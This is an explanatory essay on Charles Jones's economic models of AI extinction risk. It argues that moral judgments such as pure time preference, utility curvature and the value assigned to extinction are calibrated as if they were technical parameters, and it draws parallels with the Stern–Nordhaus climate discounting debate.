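# Ethical Value Judgments Presented as Technical Parameters in Economic Models of AI Catastrophe

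## What goes into an economic model of AI catastrophe, and which inputs are moral choices?

Economic models of AI catastrophe weigh faster growth in living standards against some chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone. The economist who builds one specifies how fast people would get richer, how likely extinction would be and how much each outcome matters, then works out how much risk is worth taking. Economists have used much the same method on climate change since the 1990s. Some of the numbers in such a model are forecasts, while others are moral judgments about whether a later life counts for less than an earlier one, whose lives count at all, and how bad it would be if everyone died. Critics object, as they long have to the climate models, that economists treat both kinds of number as parameters to fill in before running the model (a step called calibration), although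 a reader who accepts the forecasts may well reject the moral judgments.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones uses a model simple enough to solve by hand to ask how much extinction risk faster growth is worth, and under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI.

### Jones's simple model

In the model, a planner can switch on an advanced AI and later switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person (the goods and services people use, and the model's only measure of living standards) grows at a rate g, so after T years it has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year of running also carries a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. These chances compound, so humanity survives T years with probability e^(−δT). *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the earlier working paper, gives the full derivation. It also makes an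 important simplification by treating all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, when the planner picks T, after which any survivors consume c forever.

Economists score a world with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing, over time and across possible outcomes, into one number for the planner to maximise. Jones uses a utilitarian one, which, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, puts each person's welfare on a common scale and adds it up. Let u(c) be utility, the wellbeing one person gets from a year of consumption c, and let ρ be the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. For N people living at consumption level c for ever, the sum is N·u(c)/ρ. At ρ = 1 percent, an endless stream of years counts as much as 100 undiscounted years.

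Nobody knows beforehand whether humanity will survive, so the planner maximises expected utility: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add. Jones gives extinction a value of zero, which leaves a single term:

expected welfare = e^(−δT) · N·u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ

Suppose the planner now considers running the AI slightly longer. The cost is a further chance δ of losing u(c) for every person. The benefit is more consumption, g times c, each unit of it worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. N and ρ multiply both the cost and the benefit, so they drop out. The planner carries on until the cost catches up with the benefit, which happens when

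v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the cases Jones focuses on, it rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them but an extra year of life does not. Growth therefore makes the gamble less attractive.

Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay to reduce a small risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Jones assigns $10 million to a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to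 live, or $250,000 per year of life, and divides that by yearly consumption of about $40,000. A year of life is then worth about six years of consumption, so v = 6 today.

The last ingredient is the shape of u. Jones uses what economists call constant-relative-risk-aversion utility. The name means that a person takes the same view of a bet on, say, a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. One parameter, the curvature γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises:

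u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or, when γ = 1, u(c) = ū + log c

The constant ū is essential when γ is above 1. The second term is then negative, and Jones assigns death a value of zero, so without ū every life, however rich, would score below death. Adding ū puts life above zero, and the value of a statistical life determines how far above.

Suppose the AI raises growth to g = 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years, and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ = 1 percent. Then g/δ = 10. Take γ = 1, or log utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then u′(c)·c equals 1, so v(c) is ū + log c. If today's consumption is set to 1, its logarithm is zero, so ū equals today's v, which is 6. The planner should stop when v reaches 10, which requires log c to rise by 4. Since e⁴ is about 55, consumption must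 grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, so under these assumptions the best policy is to accept about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

The planner gets a modest gain for accepting that chance. Before the AI, each person's yearly utility is 6. Afterwards it is 10 with probability 0.67 and zero otherwise, for an average of 6.7. The planner accepts this 12 percent gain in expected welfare because the planner takes any gamble with a better average than the alternative. The advice is also sensitive to δ. If δ doubles to 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on.

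Jones also models the choice as a single gamble in which society either adopts the AI permanently or does without it. Here δ is a one-time probability of extinction rather than a yearly one. If U₀ is welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare with an AI that turns out well, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ)U₁ exceeds U₀. The break-even risk is therefore δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁. If the AI would double welfare, adoption is worthwhile at any risk below 50 percent. In this version growth takes time, and people are born and die in the meantime, so ρ no longer cancels out and can change δ* substantially.

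### Sorting the inputs

Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, write out the welfare formula behind climate models term by term, and the same formula fits Jones's planner. With this topic's symbols it reads

W = Σₛ pₛ Σₜ (1+ρ)^(−t) Σᵢ u(cₛₜᵢ)

Here pₛ is the probability of a possible future s, and cₛₜᵢ is what person i consumes at time t in that future. Every part of Jones's model corresponds to some part of this formula.

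The probabilities and consumption levels are matters of fact, as are g and δ, but their values are not known. Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, will probably delay the large gains and may bring the dangers forward. Jones calls the values of 1 and 2 percent for δ "completely made up", and other estimates vary widely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and then adopts 1 percent over roughly a decade as a deliberately cautious baseline. At the other end, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a figure of 75 percent, which the AI Futures Project,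 a forecasting group, gives as an example. It covers an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and the catastrophe Gan considers is an irreversible loss of human control. If that figure were read as an extinction risk and spread evenly over the 18 months, consumption would have to multiply about 250-fold in a year before Jones's log-utility planner would switch the AI on. This disagreement is much larger than most others, but it is about what will happen, so evidence can in principle narrow it.

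No evidence of that sort bears on ρ. Whether a person's wellbeing should count for less because that person lives later is a question about fairness between generations. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) likewise treats time preference as a normative parameter that is not uncertain in the way that growth or the climate is, though a planner may well be unsure what value to give it. The ethical part is easy to miss because economists often work with the consumption discount rate, r = ρ + γg, the yearly rate at which they mark down future goods. This rate combines a growth forecast (g) with a moral weight (ρ), and Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, describes such rates as combining "values" with "facts".

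Whose utility to include in the sum over i is also an ethical choice rather than a measurement. Jones's 2024 model of the single gamble adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including future generations, while the baseline in the 2025 paper on safety spending gives future generations a weight of zero. The models also track average consumption, as though AI enriched everybody equally. Jones points out that poor people, to whom extra consumption matters most, would accept more risk than rich people for the same growth, so using a single average consumer is also a choice about whose attitude to risk prevails.

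Jones sets the utility of death to zero and calls this a "free normalization". That is right for a single person weighing their own risks, because adding the same constant to the utility of being alive and of being dead changes no decision. But the model also uses this zero for extinction. It therefore treats the end of humanity as exactly as bad as the deaths of N separate people, and adds nothing for the loss of everything they share or might have gone on to do. Lashkari questions this equation of human extinction with the death of all individuals in the conference slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. In the closing paragraph of the 2023 paper, Jones grants that many people feel the two should not be symmetric and that their instinct could lead to more cautious thresholds.

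Two inputs are hard to classify as moral or empirical, and one of them is γ. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy* lists it with ρ as normative because it formalises how desirable the planner finds equality of consumption. Other economists estimate it from behaviour, as a fact about how people treat risk. Part of the difficulty, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues show, is that γ sets three things at once: how much more a loss matters when it falls on a poor person than on a rich one, how far to mark down losses in a richer future, and how heavily to weigh bad outcomes against good ones. Someone could hold firm and different views on each of these, but the formula allows only one value. The behavioural evidence can also suggest lower values than modellers usually consider. Lashkari notes that the way the value of a statistical life rises with income implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, whereas Jones concentrates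 on values of 1 and above. In the worked case, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 33 percent to 4 percent.

The other is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is estimated from real choices, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, so it is closer to an observation than ρ is. But someone has to decide whose choices to use. Kysar (2011), in *As the VSL Turns*, cites studies in which unionised workers receive far more for taking risks than other workers do, which suggests that the figure reflects bargaining power as well as how much people value their lives. Kysar considers the choice of group a value judgment, not a matter for experts. The size of the risk is another problem, because the EPA applies its figure to risks of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year and the AI in Jones's model imposes ten times that.

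Even routine updates to the inputs change the result. If we set the same $10 million against the $56,000 that Jones gives as American consumption per person in 2023, v drops to about 4.5. The log-utility planner then runs the AI for 55 years and accepts a 42 percent chance of extinction. If we instead use the $14.2 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives for 2025, v returns to 6.3, and the planner runs the AI for 37 years and accepts a 31 percent chance of extinction.

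### The charge

Two planners who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether to use the AI. Both expect 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and both accept log utility and value a year of life today at v = 6. The first scores extinction at zero, as Jones does, and runs the AI for 40 years. The second thinks extinction is worse than the deaths involved because it also rules out everything humanity might have become, and sets this additional loss at 4 on the same scale as v. This changes the stopping rule from v(c) = 10 to v(c) + 4 = 10, which is already met today, so the second planner never switches the AI on. An additional loss of 2 would lead to 20 years of use and an 18 percent cumulative risk. No experiment could show which planner is right, and a reader who saw only their recommendations would naturally assume that they had different information about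 AI.

Climate economics has had the same kind of dispute. Nicholas Stern called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus called for cuts that deepen gradually over decades. Dasgupta traced the urgency of Stern's 2006 review to the values Stern had chosen for two "fundamental ethical parameters", time preference and curvature, though newspapers had attributed it to new climate science. Stern and Nordhaus expected similar economic growth, but Nordhaus had set time preference much higher. Kelleher similarly observes in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* that a small change in one "technical parameter", the discount rate, can turn advice to go slowly into advice to take immediate and costly action.

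Zito Guerriero and colleagues argue that to call such estimates value-neutral is "to frame an inherently political question as a technical debate". Kysar complained in 2011 that moral decisions were buried in the technicalities of regression models. The complaint comes from more than one political camp. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, warns that a careless reader could mistake the choice of welfare function and discount rate for objective scientific fact.

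Jones does not claim to have found the right level of risk. The 2023 paper's stated goal is "not to provide an exact answer", since the answer depends on "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify". In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he cautions that none of the results is predictive or prescriptive. That seems a fair reply to a charge of false precision. It answers the critics' point less clearly, because "cannot precisely quantify" suggests a difficulty of measurement, which describes δ but not ρ. The 2025 paper's calibration table lists "Value of future generations", set at 0, in the same column as the length of a period, set at 10 years, and the effectiveness of safety spending, set at 0.5. In the surrounding text, Jones calls the baseline "entirely selfish" and allows that choosing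 any other weight raises "complicated philosophical issues", so it is debatable whether he has concealed anything. But the table itself does not distinguish the weight on future generations, which no data could correct, from the guesses that better data could.

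## What does the curvature of utility decide?

At γ = 1, the planner in the simple model runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 percent risk of extinction to make people 55 times richer. At γ = 2, the planner switches it off after four and a half years, when the risk is 4 percent and people are 57 percent richer. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 percent. All three planners expect the same growth and danger from the AI. They agree only if the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, because then none of them switches it on.

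Jones finds much the same pattern in the one-time gamble. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year without the AI and 10 percent with it. In an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity, the AI makes consumption infinite at once. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner accepts. In the last column, the AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | Simple model | One-time gamble, 10% growth | One-time gamble, infinite consumption | One-time gamble, 10% growth and half the death rate |
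|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-time gamble) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

### The ceiling on utility

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. The negative term in Jones's formula shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. Jones picks a new ū for each γ, so that a year of life today is always worth six years of consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, this gives:

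γ = 1: u(c) = 6 + log c

γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

γ = 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

At today's consumption, all three utility functions equal 6, and they place the same value on a small increase but different values on large ones. At 55 times today's consumption, log utility has risen to 10, while utility at γ = 2 is 6.98, just short of its ceiling of 7. A planner with γ = 2 who copied the log planner's 40-year run would therefore take a one-third chance of losing everything to raise utility by about a sixth, which would cut expected welfare from 6 to about 4.7. In slides from 2025, Jones explains the intuition by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV and that rich people lack more years in which to enjoy what they have.

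The ceiling also explains why the planner will accept only a small risk for infinite wealth when γ = 2. Infinite wealth then raises yearly utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if people otherwise stayed at today's living standard for ever. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would also carry them towards the ceiling, more slowly. Under Jones's discounting, this halves what the AI adds and lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, so far above today's 6 that the planner will accept almost any risk to reach it.

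Someone could in principle measure how sharply the utility curve bends near today's consumption by observing how people handle gambles that might make them somewhat richer or poorer. Assuming that the curve keeps bending by the same rule up to 55 times today's consumption is a very long extrapolation, since that is about the gap Jones gives between the United States and the least developed countries. Because Jones fixes the value of life at today's level, the three planners agree about the one point where there are data, and γ determines everything beyond it.

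The ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit the value of longer lives. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, Jones's planner accepts a 29 percent risk of extinction at γ = 2 and 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the lower mortality itself. Jones discounts future utility by 1 percent a year for time preference (net of births) and by another 1 percent for mortality, so halving mortality reduces the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth a third more. The planner would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for that gain alone. The gain does not depend on γ because, as Jones says, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Apart from discounting, the formula values a person's hundred-and-fiftieth year as much as the fiftieth, an assumption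 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxes in work discussed later.

### One number, several jobs

γ describes an attitude to risk, and it also governs how the planner treats inequality. Jones often discusses it in terms of risk. In the SIEPR article, he suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to take these gambles.

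Economists have a standard test for whether a value of γ is acceptable. They imagine carrying money from a rich person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and ask how much can leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile. An extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to the utility of someone consuming c. If the rich person consumes twice as much as the poor one, a dollar is worth 2^γ times as much to the poor person, so the transfer does good as long as more than 1/2^γ of the money arrives. Half of the money can leak away at γ = 1, three quarters at γ = 2, and seven eighths at γ = 3. A planner with γ = 3 would take $8,000 from one family to give just over $1,000 to another with half its income, even though almost $7,000 would be lost.

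The same arithmetic applies between generations. At 2 percent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a planner with γ = 2 and no pure time preference would give up a dollar today only if it gave people 35 years from now at least four dollars. This is the γg term in the consumption discount rate, which the next section covers. In climate policy, a high γ therefore tends to weaken the case for protecting richer descendants, whereas in Jones's model it makes the planner cautious. Anyone who raises γ from 1 to 3 because a one-in-three chance of extinction seems too high also takes a position, probably unintentionally, on taxation and on what people today owe future generations.

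People's attitudes to risk, inequality and the distribution of income over time are not related closely enough to justify using a single γ for all three. *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) surveyed more than 3,000 people about them and found only weak correlations between the answers. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate γ for each kind of choice, using a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans, 207 of whom answered again six months later.

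To measure attitudes to inequality, the interviewers asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like the respondent's than $4,000 would to a similar family with twice the income. Someone who thinks the difference would be equal has a γ of 2. For risk, respondents chose between a job with a guaranteed income and one that might double their income or cut it. For time, they chose between paying $200 for a necessary purchase now and paying more in a year, after their income had doubled. The average γ for inequality was 2.3 or 3, depending on whether the second family was poorer or richer than the respondent's. The average for large income risks was 6.6, and the median for timing was about 0.6. People who were more averse to inequality were also somewhat more averse to risk (a correlation of about 0.3), but attitudes to timing were almost unrelated to either. Kimball and colleagues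 conclude that no single γ can represent all three attitudes. The sample was small and the questions were hard, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that they differ.

### What the estimates say

Most economists who estimate γ infer it from people's behavior rather than asking them. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, uses working hours. When someone's wage rises by 1 percent, an hour of work brings in 1 percent more money, but because the person is now richer, each dollar is worth about γ percent less to them. If γ were well above 1, the second effect would dominate and people would work much less after a pay rise, which they generally don't do. From 33 sets of estimates, Chetty calculates an average γ of 0.71, or 0.97 after allowing generously for the possibility that people need to spend more when they work more. For γ to be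 above 2, people would have to cut their hours more sharply than in any of the 33 sets. Chetty contrasts this with the much higher values that other economists have inferred from insurance and asset markets, where people pay a lot to avoid risk.

Economists can also estimate γ from how people save. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption, so they should be reluctant to postpone spending when interest rates rise. A third method infers γ from income tax rates, using the old principle that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone. If a person pays 20 percent of their income in tax overall and 30 percent on the last pound, equal sacrifice implies a γ of about 1.6. This method uses real tax schedules, but it gives a value for γ only if we already accept that governments aim at equal sacrifice, which is a moral theory of taxation.

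*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) has the largest collection of results, with 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies of consumption and saving. It finds that researchers and journals favour large, statistically significant results, which exaggerates the average estimate about sevenfold. The corrected average is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The paper also collects 446 values that modellers chose for their own work, the most common of which was 10.

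If we put these values into Jones's simple model, keeping 10 percent growth, a 1 percent yearly risk and v = 6, the planner's behaviour ranges from extremely cautious to almost reckless.

| Evidence | γ | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on timing (Kimball and colleagues) | about 0.6 | never switches the AI off |
| Working hours (Chetty) | 0.71 to 0.97 | never switches it off, or stops after 53 years at 41% risk |
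| Consumption and saving, economics (Elminejad and colleagues) | about 1 | stops after 40 years at 33% risk |
| Survey questions on inequality (Kimball and colleagues) | 2.3 to 3 | stops after 2.4 to 3.6 years at 2% to 4% risk |
| Consumption and saving, finance (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | stops after 10 months to 4.5 years at 1% to 4% risk |
| Survey questions on large income risks (Kimball and colleagues) | 6.6 | stops after 11 months at 1% risk |

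Below γ = 0.9, the value of a year of life never reaches ten years of consumption, however rich people become, so the planner always accepts another year of danger for another year of growth, even as humanity's chance of survival approaches zero. Jones's tables omit this case because they start at γ = 1, but it follows from Chetty's average estimate of γ.

Better data would narrow the range of estimates from each method, but the choice of method would still depend on which of γ's roles matters most in a decision about extinction.

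### Separating risk from time

Economists have known for decades that γ ties together attitudes that need not go together. In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a way to separate two of them, and it is now standard in finance. Their method replaces γ with one number for risk and another for time. At each date the planner first looks at the uncertain future and asks what certain prospect would be equally good, using only the number for risk:

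M = (E[V′^(1−γ_risk)])^(1/(1−γ_risk))

V′ is the value of the future from next year on, and E takes the average over everything that might happen. The planner then weighs that certain prospect M against this year's consumption, using only the number for time:

V^(1−γ_time) = (1−β)·c^(1−γ_time) + β·M^(1−γ_time)

Here β is the weight on the future, which falls as pure time preference rises. If γ_risk and γ_time are equal, the planner ranks prospects just as before. If they differ, the planner can be tolerant of risk but strongly prefer steady consumption over time, or the reverse. A planner with γ_risk = 1 values an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year the same as a sure $71,000 a year. With γ_risk = 5, the equivalent sure amount is $59,000. Neither figure depends on β or γ_time.

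Elminejad and colleagues use this distinction to argue that their average risk aversion of 1 in economics does not justify log utility, because studies of saving put the corresponding number for time nearer 3. This objection matters less for Jones's simple model. All the growth there arrives at once, so γ mainly measures attitude to risk, and a γ_risk of 1 brings back the one-in-three gamble.

The separation leaves the ethical questions largely unchanged, because somebody still has to decide how bad death is. If the modeller represents extinction as zero consumption and γ_risk is 1 or more, M falls to zero whenever there is any chance of extinction, and the planner would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk. To avoid this, the modeller needs something like Jones's ū, which requires a judgment about what value to assign to extinction.

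When a model treats humanity as one person who lives forever, γ_time also combines a taste for steady consumption over a lifetime with an ethical view about inequality between people who will never meet. The two can differ greatly even within families. Córdoba and Ripoll (2018) infer from the number of children Americans have that parents are quite willing to trade their own consumption against their children's, with an elasticity of about 2.5. This corresponds to a γ of 0.4, while estimates for choices within one person's life imply a γ above 1. The way parents treat their own children is also no guide to how a planner should treat all children.

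Kimball and colleagues, who measured these attitudes, are sceptical that facts about utility can answer the ethical question of how much inequality aversion a social welfare function should have, but they think it natural in a democracy to pay attention to what citizens believe. Even then, it matters how citizens are asked. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) reports an experiment in which the most common pattern was for people to be more cautious and more impatient when choosing for others than for themselves. The section on market behaviour discusses whether a planner may use individual attitudes to risk at all.

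### Choosing γ by its conclusions

Jones shows that at any γ of 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption. "This strikes me as unappealing," Jones writes, adding that a large economic literature also concentrates on γ above 1. Jones appears to be choosing the parameter because of the moral conclusion it leads to. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar choice but present it as factual. They find that, given a "realistic level of risk aversion", a planner would pay heavily to avoid extinction and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Only unbounded utility can overturn this result, they find, and they call that case "counterfactual". It is unclear which facts it contradicts, since Chetty's average is below 1 and nobody has observed anyone's utility at the levels of wealth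 in question.

Jones's method has a good defence. Moral philosophers routinely test a principle by asking what it implies in particular cases, and revise it if they cannot accept the answer. John Rawls called the point where principles and judgments fit together reflective equilibrium. Economists have done something similar since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility partly because maximising expected money would have people pay any price to play a particular coin-tossing game. It would be odd to forbid this kind of checking where the stakes are highest. Jones is also open about making a judgment, as his use of the word "unappealing" shows.

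Modellers in finance also choose parameter values for the results they produce. Elminejad and colleagues report that many adopt a risk aversion of 10 because high values help to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. But those modellers are trying to reproduce a measured fact, whereas Jones is checking the model against a moral conviction. Economists settled on γ above 1 largely to fit saving and asset prices, so their work gives that conviction little independent support. The model cannot then be evidence for the conviction either, because if we rule out low values of γ for making the planner reckless, we learn nothing from finding that the remaining planners are careful.

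Refusing near-certain annihilation for infinite wealth is a reason to think that utility has a ceiling somewhere, but that is a much weaker claim than γ = 2. At γ = 1.01 utility has a ceiling, yet the planner still accepts a 93 percent risk of annihilation, which is hardly more appealing than accepting 100 percent. At γ = 1.5 the planner accepts 17 percent. Utility could also follow the log curve up to 55 times today's consumption and flatten only after that. A planner with that curve would refuse near-certain annihilation for infinite wealth but still run the AI for 40 years in the simple model. Yet in the simulations behind the 2025 work on safety spending, Jones draws the extinction risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending at random from wide ranges, 10 million times, and keeps the curvature at 2 throughout.

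If unappealing conclusions count against low values of γ, they should count against high ones too. With Jones's calibration and γ = 2, utility falls below zero, the value assigned to death, for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The threshold is about $11,000 at γ = 3 and about $100 under log utility. Taken literally, the formula with γ = 2 or 3 implies that a large part of humanity would be better off dead, and a planner who applied it person by person would count their extinction as a gain. Jones applies the formula to an average American consumer and draws no such conclusion. But extending it from $40,000 down to $5,700 is a much smaller extrapolation than extending it up to 55 times $40,000, and the difference between the 33 percent and 4 percent answers depends on the larger extrapolation.

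Moral objections may also better explain why the bet on infinite wealth seems so repellent. Many people would refuse it because they think that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, or that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on everyone else. Neither objection depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Raising γ also makes the planner refuse, but because the survivors would gain little from being rich. It also changes the planner's views on taxes and climate damage.

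## Should the discount rate be observed or chosen?

γ affects climate policy through the consumption discount rate, r. To derive this rate, suppose the planner can give people one extra unit of consumption t years from now. An extra unit is worth c^(−γ) to someone consuming c. By then consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gt), and the planner gives wellbeing in that year only e^(−ρt) of its weight today. The extra unit is therefore worth

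e^(−ρt)·(c₀e^(gt))^(−γ) = c₀^(−γ)·e^(−(ρ+γg)t)

A unit today is worth c₀^(−γ), so the later unit counts for e^(−rt) as much, where

r = ρ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey, who published the theory of saving behind it in 1928. The term γg reflects people getting richer, and ρ reflects the lower weight given to later wellbeing.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, with ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2. The discount rate r is then 21 percent, and the planner values $1,000 arriving in ten years at only $122 today. This rate is far above familiar market rates. *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022) cites average real returns across 16 countries from 1870 to 2015 of 0.98 percent a year on government bills and 6.89 percent on shares. But 20 of the 21 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be 2.7 times as rich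 in ten years, and only one reflects a view that their wellbeing matters less.

Extinction destroys years of life, which do not lose value as people get richer. In Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, or $240,000 at $40,000 a year. After ten years of 10 percent growth with γ = 2, it would be worth about $1.96 million. Discounting that at 21 percent (ρ of 1 percent plus γg of 20 percent) gives $240,000 again, because utility rises by about a tenth, which offsets ten years of discounting at ρ. Applying the 21 percent to today's $240,000 would give $29,000, but this ignores the rise in the value of life with income. When that rise is included, γg cancels out and wellbeing is discounted only at ρ, so the ethical disagreement about extinction is mostly about ρ.

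### Stern, Nordhaus and the two schools

Economists can also look for r in markets, as the return on investment. If an economy saved exactly as much as the planner wanted, that return would equal ρ + γg, and modellers would get the same rate whether they started from the market return or from ρ and γ. Real economies may save more or less than that, so the two rates can differ. In 1996 Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, writing for the UN's climate panel, called the two approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Economists who take the descriptive approach start with market returns and choose values of ρ and γ that fit them. Those who take the prescriptive approach decide what ρ and γ ought to be, then use a growth forecast to calculate r.

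Stern followed the prescriptive approach, with ρ = 0.1 percent, γ = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, which gives r = 1.4 percent. He set ρ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. Nordhaus wanted to match the return on capital, and used ρ = 1.5 percent, γ = 2 and growth of about 2 percent, which gives r = 5.5 percent. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5 percent. At Stern's rate, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $247,000 today, compared with about $4,100 at 5.5 percent and $11,000 at 4.5 percent. Stern would therefore pay up to sixty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage.

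Most of that gap comes from γg. If we compare only the weights on wellbeing, a year of life a century from now counts 90 percent as much as a year today with Stern's ρ, and 22 percent as much with Nordhaus's. The difference is still large, but fourfold rather than sixtyfold.

The best argument for market rates is opportunity cost. Suppose a government has $1 million to spend on people living a century from now. A project returning 1.4 percent a year would leave them about $4 million, while ordinary investments returning 5.5 percent would leave them about $245 million. Anyone who cares about those people should prefer the investments, even if they set ρ at zero. The argument assumes that successive governments would keep the money invested for a hundred years. It is also stronger for climate damage than for extinction, because more money cannot compensate people who never come to exist.

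Descriptive economists also appeal to respect for people's own choices. They argue that people's saving and borrowing show how they weigh the present against the future, and that a planner who substitutes a lower ρ overrides their choices with a personal moral conviction. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by taking the position of such a planner.

Ramsey himself thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later wellbeing. On this view, giving people less weight because of when they were born is no more justified than doing so because of where they were born. People who spend now instead of saving for old age mostly bear the consequences themselves, whereas a planner who copies their impatience imposes the consequences on people who had no say. The usual objection is that a very low ρ would require people today to sacrifice too much. In a simple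 economy where capital always earns 4 percent, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) and Stern's ρ would have people save 97.5 percent of their income. But raising γ to 2 cuts this to 49 percent without discounting anyone's wellbeing any further, so the problem may be the choice of γ rather than ρ.

### Which market rate?

The descriptive approach also requires choosing which rate to use. A modeller who used the historical return on government bills would discount less than Stern did, and value the $1 million at $375,000. One who used the return on shares would value it at about $1,000. Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, estimate the average productivity of capital at around 8 percent for advanced countries and 10 percent for healthy developing ones. Individuals are far less patient than these rates imply. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a mean discount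 rate among adults of about 33 percent a year, against around 5 percent in models of the whole economy, and notes that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. At 33 percent, $1 million in a century is worth far less than a cent.

Even if everyone agreed on a market rate, it would not determine ρ, because the Ramsey formula has two unknowns, ρ and γ. With r at 5.5 percent and growth at 2 percent, a modeller can choose γ = 2 and ρ = 1.5 percent, γ = 1 and ρ = 3.5 percent, or γ = 2.75 and ρ = 0. All three choices match the market rate, but they value a year of life a century from now at 22 percent, 3 percent and 100 percent of a year today, respectively. Measuring γ separately would in principle determine ρ, but the estimates in the previous section ranged from about 0.6 to 6.6.

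This supports the complaint in Regulation (2025), the magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, that researchers avoid the ethical questions by "falsely presenting discount rate choices" as the result of scientific inquiry. The complaint is too sweeping for climate damage, since opportunity cost is a fact about the economy. It is more convincing for extinction, where the modeller needs ρ but can observe only r in the market.

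### Asking people instead

Economists could ask the public about the discount rate. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) considers this feasible in principle but observes that in practice "the discount rate is a choice made by researchers". *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) shows one difficulty. It uses a survey of about 80,000 laypeople, but the published data contain only general indices of patience and risk-taking, so it takes the parameters of the Ramsey formula from a survey of economists.

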